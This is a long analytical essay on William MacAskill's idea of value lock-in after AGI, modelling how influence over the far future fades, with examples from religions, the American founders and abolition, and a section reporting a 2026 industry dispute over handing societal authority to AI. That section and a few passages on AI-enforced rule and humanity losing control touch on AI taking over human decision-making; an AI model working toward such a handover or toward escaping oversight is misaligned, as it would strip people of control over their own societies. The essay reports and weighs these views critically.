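Money may not be much of an obstacle, because AGI could make society extremely rich. Some goals, such as a comfortable life for everyone on Earth, need only limited wealth, and people could spend the rest on stability. Other goals, such as creating as many happy lives as possible, could use any amount. People who had such goals and cared equally about all future times would want most of the resources in space to serve those goals, so they would consider long-term stability essential.

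Values might stop changing even if nobody tried to fix them. Finnveden and colleagues think this could happen if people had invented all the major technologies, no longer died of old age, and could easily align AI with any goal, and if no set of values gave its holders a large advantage over others. They describe this combination as "not very unlikely". But people who never died could still change their minds, so this stability would probably be less exact than the kind an institution could deliberately create.

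### How ten years of power could become a million

MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity explains how rulers could achieve permanent control without planning it from the start. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. If the periods keep doubling, the first 17 add up to about 1.3 million years.

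A government might change its methods over time, beginning with surveillance and lie detection and later replacing its officials with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe both methods, and add that an AI-enforced treaty could stay in force even if both sides came to regret it. They also think major powers might create a world government simply to manage the dangers of explosive progress.

Locking in values gradually would be easier in several ways. The rulers would not have to commit all the resources at once, have all the technology at the beginning, or even know which values they wanted to preserve. They might begin by securing only their own position and add particular laws later. Similarly, the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral rules and gradually extend them.

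However, doubling the length of each period is not enough. If the rulers had a 95% chance of surviving each one, they would have only a 42% chance of surviving all 17, and almost no chance of surviving several hundred. Permanent control requires the risk in each period to fall quickly as the periods get longer. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, and keeps halving. The chance of never losing power is then about 81%. But because the periods are also doubling, the yearly risk has to fall by three-quarters each time, from about 1% in the first period to about 0.06% in the third.

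Such rapid improvement is plausible while AI is replacing unreliable officials and rivals are falling behind. It is less plausible once the main remaining danger is something the rulers don't understand, such as a flaw that all their AI systems share. The rulers also have to keep wanting the same thing, because a government could become more secure in every period and still abandon its original values.

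### Does a constant yearly chance make lock-in certain?

Finnveden and colleagues also give a general reason to expect stability eventually. If a society has the same chance p of entering a stable state every year, the chance that it has not done so after t years is (1 − p)^t, which approaches zero as t grows. Civilisation could last for millions of years, so even a very small yearly chance would almost certainly lead to stability.

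| Yearly chance of entering a stable state | By 2100 | Within 1,000 years | Within 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | Over 99.99% | Practically certain |
| 0.1% | 7% | 63% | Practically certain |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 10% | Over 99.99% |

This argument fails if the yearly chance falls fast enough. Suppose it is 1% this year and then shrinks by a fiftieth every year, perhaps because countries get better at stopping anyone from seizing control. The chance that society *ever* enters a stable state is then only about 39%.

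Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if stable states that seem fairly likely now became permanently very unlikely, something must have made them so, and society would already have stabilised to some extent. This is a fair point about stability in general, but it doesn't establish value lock-in. A world that reliably prevented anyone from fixing its values would be stable in that one respect, but its values could keep changing.

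The argument also leaves open when lock-in would happen. At 0.1% a year, the average wait would be a thousand years, and the people with the most influence over the result would probably live long after everyone alive today. We can't estimate the annual chance from history, because if lock-in requires AGI, the chance has been close to zero until now. Showing that lock-in is likely this century requires reasons to think the chance will be high soon after AGI arrives. MacAskill tries to provide them by pointing to rapid change, longer lives and the advantage that a small lead in AI could give one country.

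### Why they might hold back

Finnveden and colleagues think that getting different powers to agree would be a much larger obstacle than the cost. A country would be unlikely to accept a permanent world constitution written by its main rival. AI might make agreement easier, because rivals could jointly design systems to enforce a compromise. But a compromise that permanently excluded all other values would also be a lock-in. Disagreement might therefore delay lock-in or change which values people lock in without preventing it, and it would not stop a country strong enough to ignore the others.

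People may also be reluctant to build an institution whose goal they could not change later. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody might want to do so. Most people have changed their minds about something important and can imagine doing so again. Someone who thought there was even a 10% chance of being wrong about morality would have a strong reason to keep the goal changeable.

However, rulers can bind everyone else and keep a way out for themselves. A dictator could build an army of AI systems that obeyed all of the dictator's future orders and nobody else's. Whether this locked in the dictator's values would depend on how likely the dictator was to change them. MacAskill is pessimistic about this, because people often improve their moral views when others challenge them, and a dictator need never listen to an opposing argument. He also thinks people who seize power over the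 whole world are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. If he is right, the people least willing to bind themselves permanently may also be the least likely to gain the power to do so.

The most ambitious proposal for keeping values open to change is the long reflection, which Ord discusses in *The Precipice*. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take its time deciding what to do with the universe. This would require considerable stability, because someone would have to prevent wars and stop any group from seizing control during the deliberation. Finnveden and colleagues describe such an arrangement, which only the results of the deliberation could change.

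A long reflection might still end in lock-in. Over hundreds of years, people could grow so confident in their values that they were very unlikely ever to move far from them, perhaps without any single moment when lock-in occurred. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a small ruling group could go through the same long reflection on its own while everyone else lived under its dictatorship.

If all of humanity took part, the people living during the reflection would have most of the influence over the final values. People alive now could affect whether the reflection happened and who could take part. That choice might still be very important, but it would be different from choosing the values themselves.

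### Forecasts and the dispute of November 2026

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, according to figures MacAskill cited in August 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a median forecast of mid-2030, made in February 2025, for the first "general AI system". Such a system would have to pass a range of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which it passes for a human. The lock-in argument defines AGI more strictly, requiring AI to match any person at every task for no more money.

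AI has advanced quickly since those forecasts. In November 2026, an Anthropic employee announced a proof, produced with the company's Claude AI model, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning are convincing people in the industry that superintelligence is imminent.

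If lock-in requires AGI, the chance of AGI by 2100 is an upper limit on the chance of lock-in by then. The stabilising technology would also have to arrive in time, some powerful group would have to use it, and the attempt would have to work. If the 90% figure is right and each of these further steps has even odds, the chance of lock-in this century is about 11%. MacAskill thinks lasting effects of some kind are considerably more likely than this, partly because he also counts changes that only make a permanent outcome more probable.

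Whether people will give AI that much authority has become a public dispute. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that after the Riemann announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Wang also said he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint. He objected to people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable, and urged companies to change course.

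Three days later, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with discussions inside the company and remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. On another occasion, he said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

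Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between letting AI govern a society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called the first "a terrible idea" and had mixed views about the second (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also wrote that companies may need to limit how independently AI builds new AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he did not address his earlier remarks and that Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

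Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea." The leaders of both companies thus publicly reject such a handover. They still have to decide how much work AI should do on its own, and at what point that work amounts to governing.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect AI to end up running companies and governments whether or not anyone wants it to, a view he calls the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard in October that he despised this view. He argued that its supporters had overestimated how fast AI would displace people, since they would have predicted far more unemployment by now. But he admitted that he could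 be wrong, and said that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people, society might have to give up many basic principles of liberalism. He later published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his personal opinion.

None of these people proposed to fix values permanently, and giving AI authority does not by itself lock values in. A parliament could let AI run its hospitals one year and take back control the next. A handover would lock in values only if the people or AI systems in power became very unlikely to change course afterwards. Lock-in could also happen under human control, because a small group of people with obedient AI could carry out the kind of plan MacAskill describes.

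The statements are also weak evidence of what anyone will do. Executives made them while public opposition to AI was growing, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Ball's worry about competition may be more useful, because it describes how people could give up control even if most of them, including the heads of the AI companies, would rather keep it.

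### When lock-in could begin, and when it would be too late

A forecast that lock-in will happen "this century" could refer to when the technology first makes it possible, when someone takes the first steps, or when nobody is likely ever to undo it. These dates could be far apart and come in almost any order, as three imaginary histories show.

| Imaginary history | First steps | Technology is ready | Can no longer be undone |
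|---|---|---|---|
| A country writes a constitution and, much later, wins a race to build AGI and enforces the constitution worldwide | 1787 | 2040 | 2060 |
| A coalition gains a lead that no rival can challenge, then slowly develops AI with stable goals | 2035 | 2070 | 2040 |
| All countries begin a long reflection and gradually settle on their values | 2050 | 2040 | 2500 |

The first history is close to one of MacAskill's examples. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years while the country has become much more powerful. If the United States developed superintelligence first and the resulting world order relied on AI to enforce similar ideas, the founders would have helped shape the very distant future. They could not have known this. Many other constitutions from their time did not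 last, and people can usually tell only afterwards which first steps mattered.

The second history illustrates MacAskill's warning that the point of no return might come well before permanent control is possible. In 2055, the coalition's AI would still be too unreliable to preserve values for a million years. But if the coalition was secure enough to keep power until it solved that problem, nobody outside it could change the outcome. MacAskill thinks a group may already be able to reach lock-in escape velocity, because AGI could arrive within the time a well-entrenched government can expect to survive.

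In the third history, the technology is ready centuries before anyone's values become fixed. People living in 2300 could then have more influence over the final result than people living now. Forecasts of AGI help estimate when the technology will be ready. The outcome could be settled before then or long after, depending mostly on who holds power and what they want.

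## How much influence over the future would fall in the decades before lock-in?

MacAskill graphs the lock-in view on a time axis a million years long, with a single spike of influence at the point marked "now". The spike represents a few decades or a century. He also sketches six other ways influence might vary over time, and says none of them fits this view.

The graph's scale can be misleading, because a window of 10,000 years would fill only a hundredth of the time axis and still look like a spike, even though people alive this century might have just 1% of the influence inside it. MacAskill calls the graph an approximation and adds in a footnote that earlier people could also have been very influential if they had a chance to prevent extinction or to shape the values of those alive at lock-in. Parents, preachers and lawmakers have always tried to shape the values of those who come after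 them, so the second exception could cover much of history.

### Why influence would gather just before lock-in

Influence over the distant future is concentrated just before lock-in only if the effects of people's actions fade before lock-in and last after it. If effects also faded after lock-in, nobody at any time could do much to shape the distant future. If they lasted equally well before it, someone who founded a religion three thousand years ago would have as much influence on the final outcome as someone who founded one last year.

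In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. In *What We Owe the Future*, he compares it to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it hardens. Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of the claims behind this argument contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history has a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

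AGI might eventually lock in a society's values. While those values are still easy to change, a person can influence them more easily, but later people can also undo that influence more easily. Someone who greatly changes a society's values fifty years before lock-in may therefore have less effect on which values are locked in than someone who changes them slightly in the final year.

Preventing extinction is different, because no later change of opinion can undo it. If someone in 1600 had saved humanity from dying out, everything since would have depended on that. The graph therefore assumes that people in the past had few such chances. MacAskill thinks this was true in 1600, when nobody knew about the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes or could have prevented it. The assumption is harder to defend for the people who kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war, if such a war could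 have ended humanity.

### An illustration of how influence fades

As an illustration, suppose a world's dominant values take one of two forms, A or B. In each 25-year generation, the world switches to the other form with probability p. When lock-in happens, whichever form is dominant becomes permanent.

If the chance that the world holds A is q in one generation, it is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or p + (1 − 2p)q, in the next. If reformers raise q by 10 percentage points, the next generation's chance therefore rises by only 10 × (1 − 2p) points, which is 6 points when p = 20%. An effect that begins k generations before lock-in shrinks to (1 − 2p)^k of its original size by lock-in.

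| Chance of a switch per generation | Effect left after 100 years | Effect left after 425 years | Effect left after 2,000 years | Share of all influence in the last century before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 0.017% | Practically none | 87% |
| 5% | 66% | 17% | 0.02% | 34% |
| 1% | 92% | 71% | 20% | 8% |

The last column adds up the influence of every generation before lock-in, assuming that each can change the values of its own time by the same amount. Influence spikes sharply just before lock-in if dominant values change about once a century. If they change only once in 2,500 years, the last century has just 8% of the influence and earlier generations have the rest.

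Fewer people also shared the influence in the past, as MacAskill points out in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Even if more was at stake in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, one altruist might have had more effect in the seventeenth, when only a fifth as many people were alive.

Suppose lock-in were about to happen now. In 1600, 17 generations ago, the world had about one fifteenth of today's population. If everyone in a generation has an equal share of its influence, a person in 1600 began with about 15 times as large a share as a person today. With p = 20%, only 0.017% of the effect survives, so the person in 1600 had about 1/400 as much influence as a person today. With p = 1%, 71% survives, and the person in 1600 had about 11 times as much. These figures measure only causal influence, not whether anyone knew enough to use it.

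The two people have equal influence if p is about 7.4%, meaning that dominant values switch once every 340 years on average. If values usually last longer than that, the typical person in 1600 had more influence over the lock-in than the typical person now. This advantage would not keep growing further back in time, because population grew much more slowly before 1600. The loss from influence fading over time would eventually outweigh the gain from being part of a smaller population.

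Religions and constitutions that have lasted for centuries are natural examples of how values can persist, but they also make it harder to argue that this century is pivotal. The better values persisted in the past, the larger the share of influence over lock-in that earlier generations had. The claim is strongest if AGI makes values far more durable than they have ever been.

### How long religions and philosophies have lasted

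Religions are an obvious place to look for lasting values. In surveys covering 117 countries and territories, 91% of adults aged 18 to 54 still had the religion they were raised in, or still had none if they were raised without one, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* (2025). The figure was 99% for people raised Hindu or Muslim, 83% for Christians and 78% for Buddhists. If a family converted in 1600 and each generation since then kept the new faith at one of these rates, the chance of an unbroken line of believers to the present would be 84% at the Muslim rate but only 4% at the Christian rate.

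In the illustration, p is the chance that the dominant values of a whole society change, whereas these rates measure switching by individuals. Many people can switch without changing a religion's size if equal numbers join and leave. Few people left or joined Islam or Hinduism, and the numbers roughly balanced. Christianity lost about 17 of every 100 people who grew up in it and gained between 5 and 6, a net loss of 11.6. If every generation lost members at that rate, and birth rates were the same for everyone, the Christian share of the population would halve in about 140 years.

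People also switch religion more in richer countries. The median share who had switched was 18% in the most developed countries and 3% in the least developed, though laws in some countries, such as Algeria and Malaysia, penalise leaving Islam. Since most past societies were poor, religious loyalties may have faded slowly for centuries and only recently begun to fade faster.

A late burst of change would greatly reduce the influence of earlier generations, because the losses multiply. If p were 1% for 16 generations and 40% in the last one before lock-in, only 14% of an effect from 1600 would survive, compared with 71% if p had stayed at 1%. An upheaval caused by AI could therefore shift influence towards the period just before lock-in, even if values had been stable for most of history. It would also weaken the influence of people today if it came between their actions and lock-in.

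A religion can also keep its name while its values change. European Christians in 1600 commonly believed that slavery was natural, that women and people of other faiths had a lower moral standing, and that heretics deserved violence. Most Christians today reject all of this. MacAskill still allows that shaping the values of the time, including through religious institutions, may have been one good way for someone in 1600 to influence the distant future. Whether it was depends on the values in question, since a preacher in 1600 may have had a lasting effect on how people worship but almost none on how they treat unbelievers.

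Confucianism is another common example. A film based on MacAskill's book, by the video channel A Happier World, traces it to a long period of war in China that began about 2,600 years ago, when many philosophies, known as the Hundred Schools of Thought, competed. The Qin dynasty, which united the country, favoured a rival school. The Han dynasty then adopted Confucianism, and China continued to test candidates for office on Confucian texts until 1905. If this counts as a single set of values, it was dominant for about 80 generations, which would suggest that p is close to 1%.

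But Confucianism is famous because it won out over its rivals, most of which had little influence on later governments. A philosopher who joined one of the Hundred Schools could not have counted on two thousand years of success. An estimate of p based only on traditions that survived will be too low because it leaves out the ones that failed.

### The American founders

The American founders are a more direct test, because some of them thought about lasting influence. John Adams, later the second president, wrote that the country's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". He added that if they began badly, only an accident could put them right. MacAskill thinks that most people at earlier turning points knew too little to recognise or use their opportunity, but that some of the founders may have been exceptions.

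About ten generations have passed since the US Constitution was written. About 35% of the founders' effect would have survived with p = 5%, but only 0.6% with p = 20%. Even so, only 55 delegates attended the convention, so each could still have had far more influence than an ordinary person today. It is fairer to compare them with the few officials and company heads who may make the main decisions about AGI. If 55 such people made an equally important choice at the moment of lock-in, each would have about three times as much influence as a delegate with p = 5%, and about 165 times as much with p = 20%.

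It is again hard to say which of the founders' values have survived. Elections and the separation of powers remain, but the Constitution also protected slavery, which the country abolished only after a civil war.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Influence over the future depends on whether an outcome would have happened anyway, as well as on how long it lasts. Plant (2023) explains in a review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, that MacAskill's book judges the long-term value of an outcome by multiplying three factors: significance (how good or bad it is on average while it lasts), persistence (how long it lasts), and contingency (whether, and for how long, it would have come about anyway). The book's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery.

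In the late 1780s, a small group of activists in London began a campaign against the slave trade. Within a few years, people all over Britain were petitioning Parliament and refusing to buy slave-grown sugar. Britain banned the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s refuted the first part by showing that the Atlantic slave economy stayed profitable well into the nineteenth century.

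*Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) reports that almost all scholarship on abolition now at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. The historian Christopher Brown, whose work MacAskill relies on, calls the origins of the movement "deeply contingent". Most Britons already felt that slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. The American Revolution made slavery and freedom a political issue and led people to ask what the empire was for. Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers who wanted a clearer group identity, then found the cause useful.

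MacAskill puts more weight on the choices of the activists, and Brown on the circumstances. If the movement could not have succeeded unless Britain lost its American colonies, some of the people with the most influence over slavery were generals and ministers who were not thinking about it.

Plant guesses that the early activists brought abolition forward only by decades, because in other movements, such as those for women's rights and animal rights, many people seem to have had the same ideas at about the same time. He argues that even 300 years would be disappointingly short for a book that takes a million-year view, and he finds no example in the book that convincingly meets all three criteria.

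This objection is strong if history simply continues, but it can fail if lock-in comes early. Suppose that without the activists Britain would have abolished slavery in 2133, 300 years later than it did. If lock-in came in 2100, slavery would still exist and might become permanent. If the delay had been only 50 years, slavery would have ended in 1883, and the activists would have made no difference to what was locked in. Their influence on the locked-in values therefore depends on whether slavery would have ended before lock-in without them.

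Lock-in can therefore turn a change in timing into a permanent difference. An earlier lock-in would also preserve more of the effects of what people did in the past. If lock-in is a thousand years away, a change that would have happened anyway within 300 years makes no difference to what gets locked in. But if lock-in is twenty years away, much of the influence may belong to reformers of the last two or three centuries, because many of their changes might otherwise not have happened in time.

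### What statistics can tell about persistence

Economists have tried to measure persistence more systematically by checking whether places that differed centuries ago still differ today. They have linked medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis, and the slave trade to poverty in modern Africa. These correlations often look extremely strong, but Conley and Kelly (2024) show in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that they can easily be spurious, because neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons.

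A simulation study scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two random numbers, one to represent its past and one its present. The two sets of numbers were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values. A common statistical method should have found a significant link between the two sets in about 5% of such simulations, but it found one in 38%.

Conley and Kelly then took a leading result from each of 30 published studies and applied a method that corrects for the problem. Only two of the 30 remained significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. They write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

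No one can therefore say with much confidence whether dominant values have lasted more or less than 340 years, the duration at which people in 1600 and people today would have equal influence. The answer probably differs between values. The spread of a religion may have depended heavily on people who lived a thousand years ago, while attitudes to a new technology may depend almost entirely on people alive now. If a lock-in fixed both, influence over the future would not be concentrated in a single period.

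### If lock-in takes a long time to arrive

Influence would also spread into later centuries if lock-in remained possible for many centuries before it happened. Suppose lock-in has the same chance of happening in every century once people have the technology, and the effects of one century's actions fade completely by the next. Each century's share of the influence then equals the chance that lock-in happens in that century.

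If the chance of lock-in is 50% per century, half of the influence over the future falls in the first century and a quarter in the second. If the chance is 1% per century, lock-in takes a hundred centuries on average. The first century then has only 1% of the influence, and the first 69 centuries together have half.

When effects fade more slowly, people in the first century can also influence a lock-in that comes much later. The next table combines the two processes by giving the average share of a first-century effect that survives until lock-in. An effect counts as undiminished if lock-in comes in that same century.

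| Chance of lock-in per century | Values switch with a 20% chance per generation | Values switch with a 1% chance per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 93% |
| 1% | 1% | 12% |

Persistence therefore gives people today more influence over a distant lock-in, but it also gives their ancestors more influence, so it both adds to and reduces the importance of this century.

MacAskill's book describes both "this century" and "the next few centuries" as the period that might determine the future, in passages that *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reprints. If lock-in had a 20% chance of happening in each century, it would have a 49% chance of happening within three centuries. The next few centuries could therefore be extraordinarily important even if this one were unlikely to settle anything.

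If the chance of lock-in is the same every century, the first century is the most influential, because an early lock-in rules out all later ones. In a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post, Carl Shulman argued that this gives earlier periods a strong advantage once lock-in is possible, and that their smaller populations add to it. But the advantage can be tiny. At a 1% chance per century, the first century has 1% of the influence and the second has 0.99%.

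The chance of lock-in might also rise as the technology improves, as Shulman's comment allows. If it were 1% in each of the first two centuries and 10% in the third, the third century would have almost ten times as much influence as the first. This could happen if AGI arrived soon but people needed two centuries to learn how to keep its goals stable.

There are reasons to think such a window would eventually close. In his 2020 paper, MacAskill points out that civilisation is still small and confined to one planet, and that its members can message each other almost instantly. Once people have settled other stars, a message to the nearest one will take more than four years. Economic growth also cannot continue at today's rate. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy.

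But these facts suggest a window of thousands of years rather than decades. MacAskill thinks people may remain mostly on Earth for thousands or even tens of thousands of years. Even if they spread through the solar system, one group could still communicate with everyone else fairly easily, because light crosses the full width of the asteroid belt in about an hour.

### If this century settles only part of the future

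Lock-in may also be partial. A treaty might permanently ban certain weapons but leave everything else open, or one country might become dominant without yet deciding what to do with its power. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average) will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

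Suppose three independent coin tosses with equal stakes will decide how good the future is. Each toss accounts for a third of the variance. MacAskill's estimate is equivalent to saying that one of the three takes place this century.

A third of the variance is an enormous share for one century. Suppose civilisation lasts another billion years, or ten million centuries, and the remaining two thirds is spread evenly over them. Each later century would then settle one fifteen-millionth of the total, which is one five-millionth of this century's share.

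However, there is no good reason to expect influence to be spread evenly over later centuries. The reasons a burst of influence is possible this century could also apply to a later one. If one later century settled more than half of what remained, it would be more important than this one. A century that settled just a tenth of the total would still rival this one for some purposes, especially if people then were much better informed.

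MacAskill gives the estimate as his own view and does not calculate it. Variance can also fall without anyone having influence. If the outcome of a war depended on the weather, for example, the war would settle a great deal, but no one could have controlled the result. The estimate is therefore better understood as a guess about how much will be settled than about how much people can influence.

### Later turning points

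MacAskill's 2019 post lists several future events that could rival the present in influence. A final world war might leave one culture in control. A world government might adopt a constitution that lasts indefinitely or shapes a later lock-in. One religion might replace all others and atheism, perhaps because its members have more children. Settling other solar systems, and later other galaxies, might determine who owns most of the resources people can ever reach.

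Space settlement is probably the strongest candidate. MacAskill compares an auction of solar systems to the land purchases of the United States. The country paid $15 million (about $250 million in today's money) for the Louisiana territory, which makes up 23% of its land. Alaska cost about $120 million in today's money and now produces $54 billion a year. If distant stars took thousands of years to repay an investment, most bidders might have little interest in them, and anyone who cared about the far future could buy an enormous share cheaply.

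This does not necessarily make the present century less important. If settlement began soon after AGI, the two turning points would fall close together, and some of the remaining two thirds might also be decided within a few decades. If settlement took another five thousand years, it would be a separate and possibly larger turning point.

A later century could also decide more of the future while giving each person less influence. Suppose this century decides one third of the future and the settlement of space decides the other two thirds, but a thousand times as many people are alive by then. The average person would then have 1/500 as much influence as the average person today. Shulman made this point about the settlement of other galaxies. If the population by then were billions of times larger than during the settlement of the solar system, he thought that period could not be the most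 influential time for an individual, unless a lasting outcome was also vastly more likely then.

MacAskill replied that this was too strong, because being part of a small population doesn't give people more influence if they cannot affect the outcome. If nobody could predict the effects of their actions until they had computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people would live in a very populous age. Another commenter on the post suggested that influence per person is probably highest either in the earliest generations, when very few people were alive, or in the last one before lock-in. The present would then stand out only if lock-in were close.

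### What remains if lock-in is impossible

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he counts lock-in among the weaker parts of that argument. To consider how much depends on lock-in, he imagines that advanced AI transforms the world this century but that billions of years of unpredictable change follow.

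Even then, he argues, this would be humanity's last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them. That is a good reason to pay attention to the present, but it does not support the claim that influence over the distant future would spike. In the illustration with two forms of values, effects keep fading if there is no lock-in. Even with p = 1%, less than a thousandth of an effect would remain after about 8,600 years. People who shaped the transition might therefore have enormous influence over the next few thousand years but hardly any over the billion years after that.

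Karnofsky's other, more ambitious argument starts from three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever features of society they choose. Military competition might continue and fill the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, a predictable outcome that nobody chose. Or the world might stay truly dynamic, with important events that no one can foresee, perhaps because people deliberately prevent the other two futures. If all three are possible now and this century determines which one happens, he thinks there is a good case for calling it the most important century, even if the world stays dynamic.

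Creating an open future would then be a decisive event in itself, but only if the openness lasted. That brings back MacAskill's lock-in paradox, because a very stable institution would have to keep preventing both lock-in and unlimited competition.

Without such an institution, the dynamic world would probably be temporary, since even a small constant chance of lock-in adds up over time. People today could greatly influence whether the dynamic period begins, but those alive near its end would have more say over what replaced it.

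## Who could use that influence, and would it be better to wait?

Events in one period can determine most of the future even if hardly anyone alive then can affect the result. Most people don't know what would help or can't reach those who decide. Waiting could give people time to learn what would help, but it could also make the decision-makers harder to reach.

### The argument from growing knowledge

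MacAskill gives an inductive argument for waiting. People's influence has grown over time, mainly because they have gained knowledge and better opportunities. Both trends will probably continue, so the people we could pass our resources to should be more influential than we are.

MacAskill's main evidence is a comparison with a well-educated European of 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, that piles of straw produced mice, and that a corpse would bleed in the presence of its murderer. This person had no modern science and no idea how long the future might be. MacAskill puts even more weight on their moral beliefs, many of which people now reject. If they had tried to improve the distant future, they might well have made it worse, so he thinks we should prefer that they had saved their money for us.

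He makes the same claim, less firmly, about 1920 and 1970. Scientists worked out only in the 1980s that a nuclear war might darken and cool the whole planet. Population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may never begin, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. People today still can't forecast reliably more than a few years ahead, don't know how large a disaster civilisation could recover from, and have no good theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous benefits.

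In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Carl Shulman disputes the more recent part of this record. Alan Turing and other founders of computing discussed the dangers of AI, and people feared engineered plagues early in the twentieth century. An altruist in 1960 could have started fields of research that nobody was working on, and founding a field usually does far more per person than enlarging it by 1% later. Shulman finds it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present to reduce such risks. MacAskill concedes that he was probably wrong to say people before 1990 could not have known about the risks of AI. But he is unsure whether he would have picked out AI in the 1950s, and notes that a group of idealistic futurists in the late 1980s focused on nanotechnology.

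Knowledge therefore grows while the easiest opportunities get used up, and either effect could be larger in a given period.

The moral part of the argument also assumes that values improve over time rather than just change. If they only change, a Victorian would have had no reason to leave money to later people who would spend it on aims the Victorian rejected. MacAskill leans towards the view that there are moral truths to discover, so he expects later people to know better. But anyone who thinks that bad values might soon be locked in can't also take for granted that the next people to hold power will be wiser.

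### What a lock-in date changes

The inductive argument applies only while the outcome is still open. If values became fixed in 2100, people in 2200 might understand ethics and history far better than we do but be unable to change those values. Influence would rise with knowledge until 2100 and then fall to almost nothing.

To illustrate the value of better knowledge, MacAskill supposes that you have a 60% chance of using a sum of money well and a later person has an 80% chance. In that case, you should pass the money on. But if lock-in might happen first, then ignoring any interest, passing it on is better only if there is more than a 75% chance that the outcome will still be open, since 75% of 80% is 60%.

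The other reason to wait is that savings earn interest. At a real return of 5% a year, they grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill also considers the savings' share of the world economy, which grows more slowly because the economy is growing too. The last column below assumes the economy grows by 4% a year.

| Years of saving | Growth of the fund | Growth of its share of the world economy |
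|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 20 | 2.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 50 | 11-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 100 | 130-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 200 | 17,000-fold | 6.8-fold |

A lock-in 20 years away therefore removes most, but not all, of the gain from saving. Suppose the later person has the 80% chance of success and 2.7 times as much money, and that each pound still does as much good. Waiting 20 years is then better if the chance that the outcome will still be open is above 28%. If only the fund's share of the economy matters, that threshold rises to 62%. Share of the economy is probably the more accurate measure for anyone who wants to influence governments or large companies, because those are growing richer too.

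Nobody knows when lock-in might happen, so it is more realistic to treat it as a yearly risk. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of lock-in and a 2% chance that the fund is stolen or falls into the hands of people with other aims. The expected gain over 200 years then drops from 17,000-fold to about 41-fold. That average depends on a chance of about 1 in 400 that, after 200 years, the fund has survived and the outcome is still open.

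MacAskill thought a 2% yearly risk of losing the money was too pessimistic. A commenter on the 2019 post replied that charities with clear founding values seem to keep to them for only about a decade after their founders leave. That suggests a yearly risk of roughly 10%, twice the 5% return, which would give a fund only a 12% chance of keeping its purpose for 20 years. MacAskill answered that donors could do better by stating their aims precisely, choosing successors very carefully and spreading the money across many countries. Benjamin Franklin, by contrast, left money for loans to apprentices who wanted to start businesses, an aim that depended too much on the economy of his day. The commenter thought MacAskill's precautions resembled what some religious groups had already tried without lasting success.

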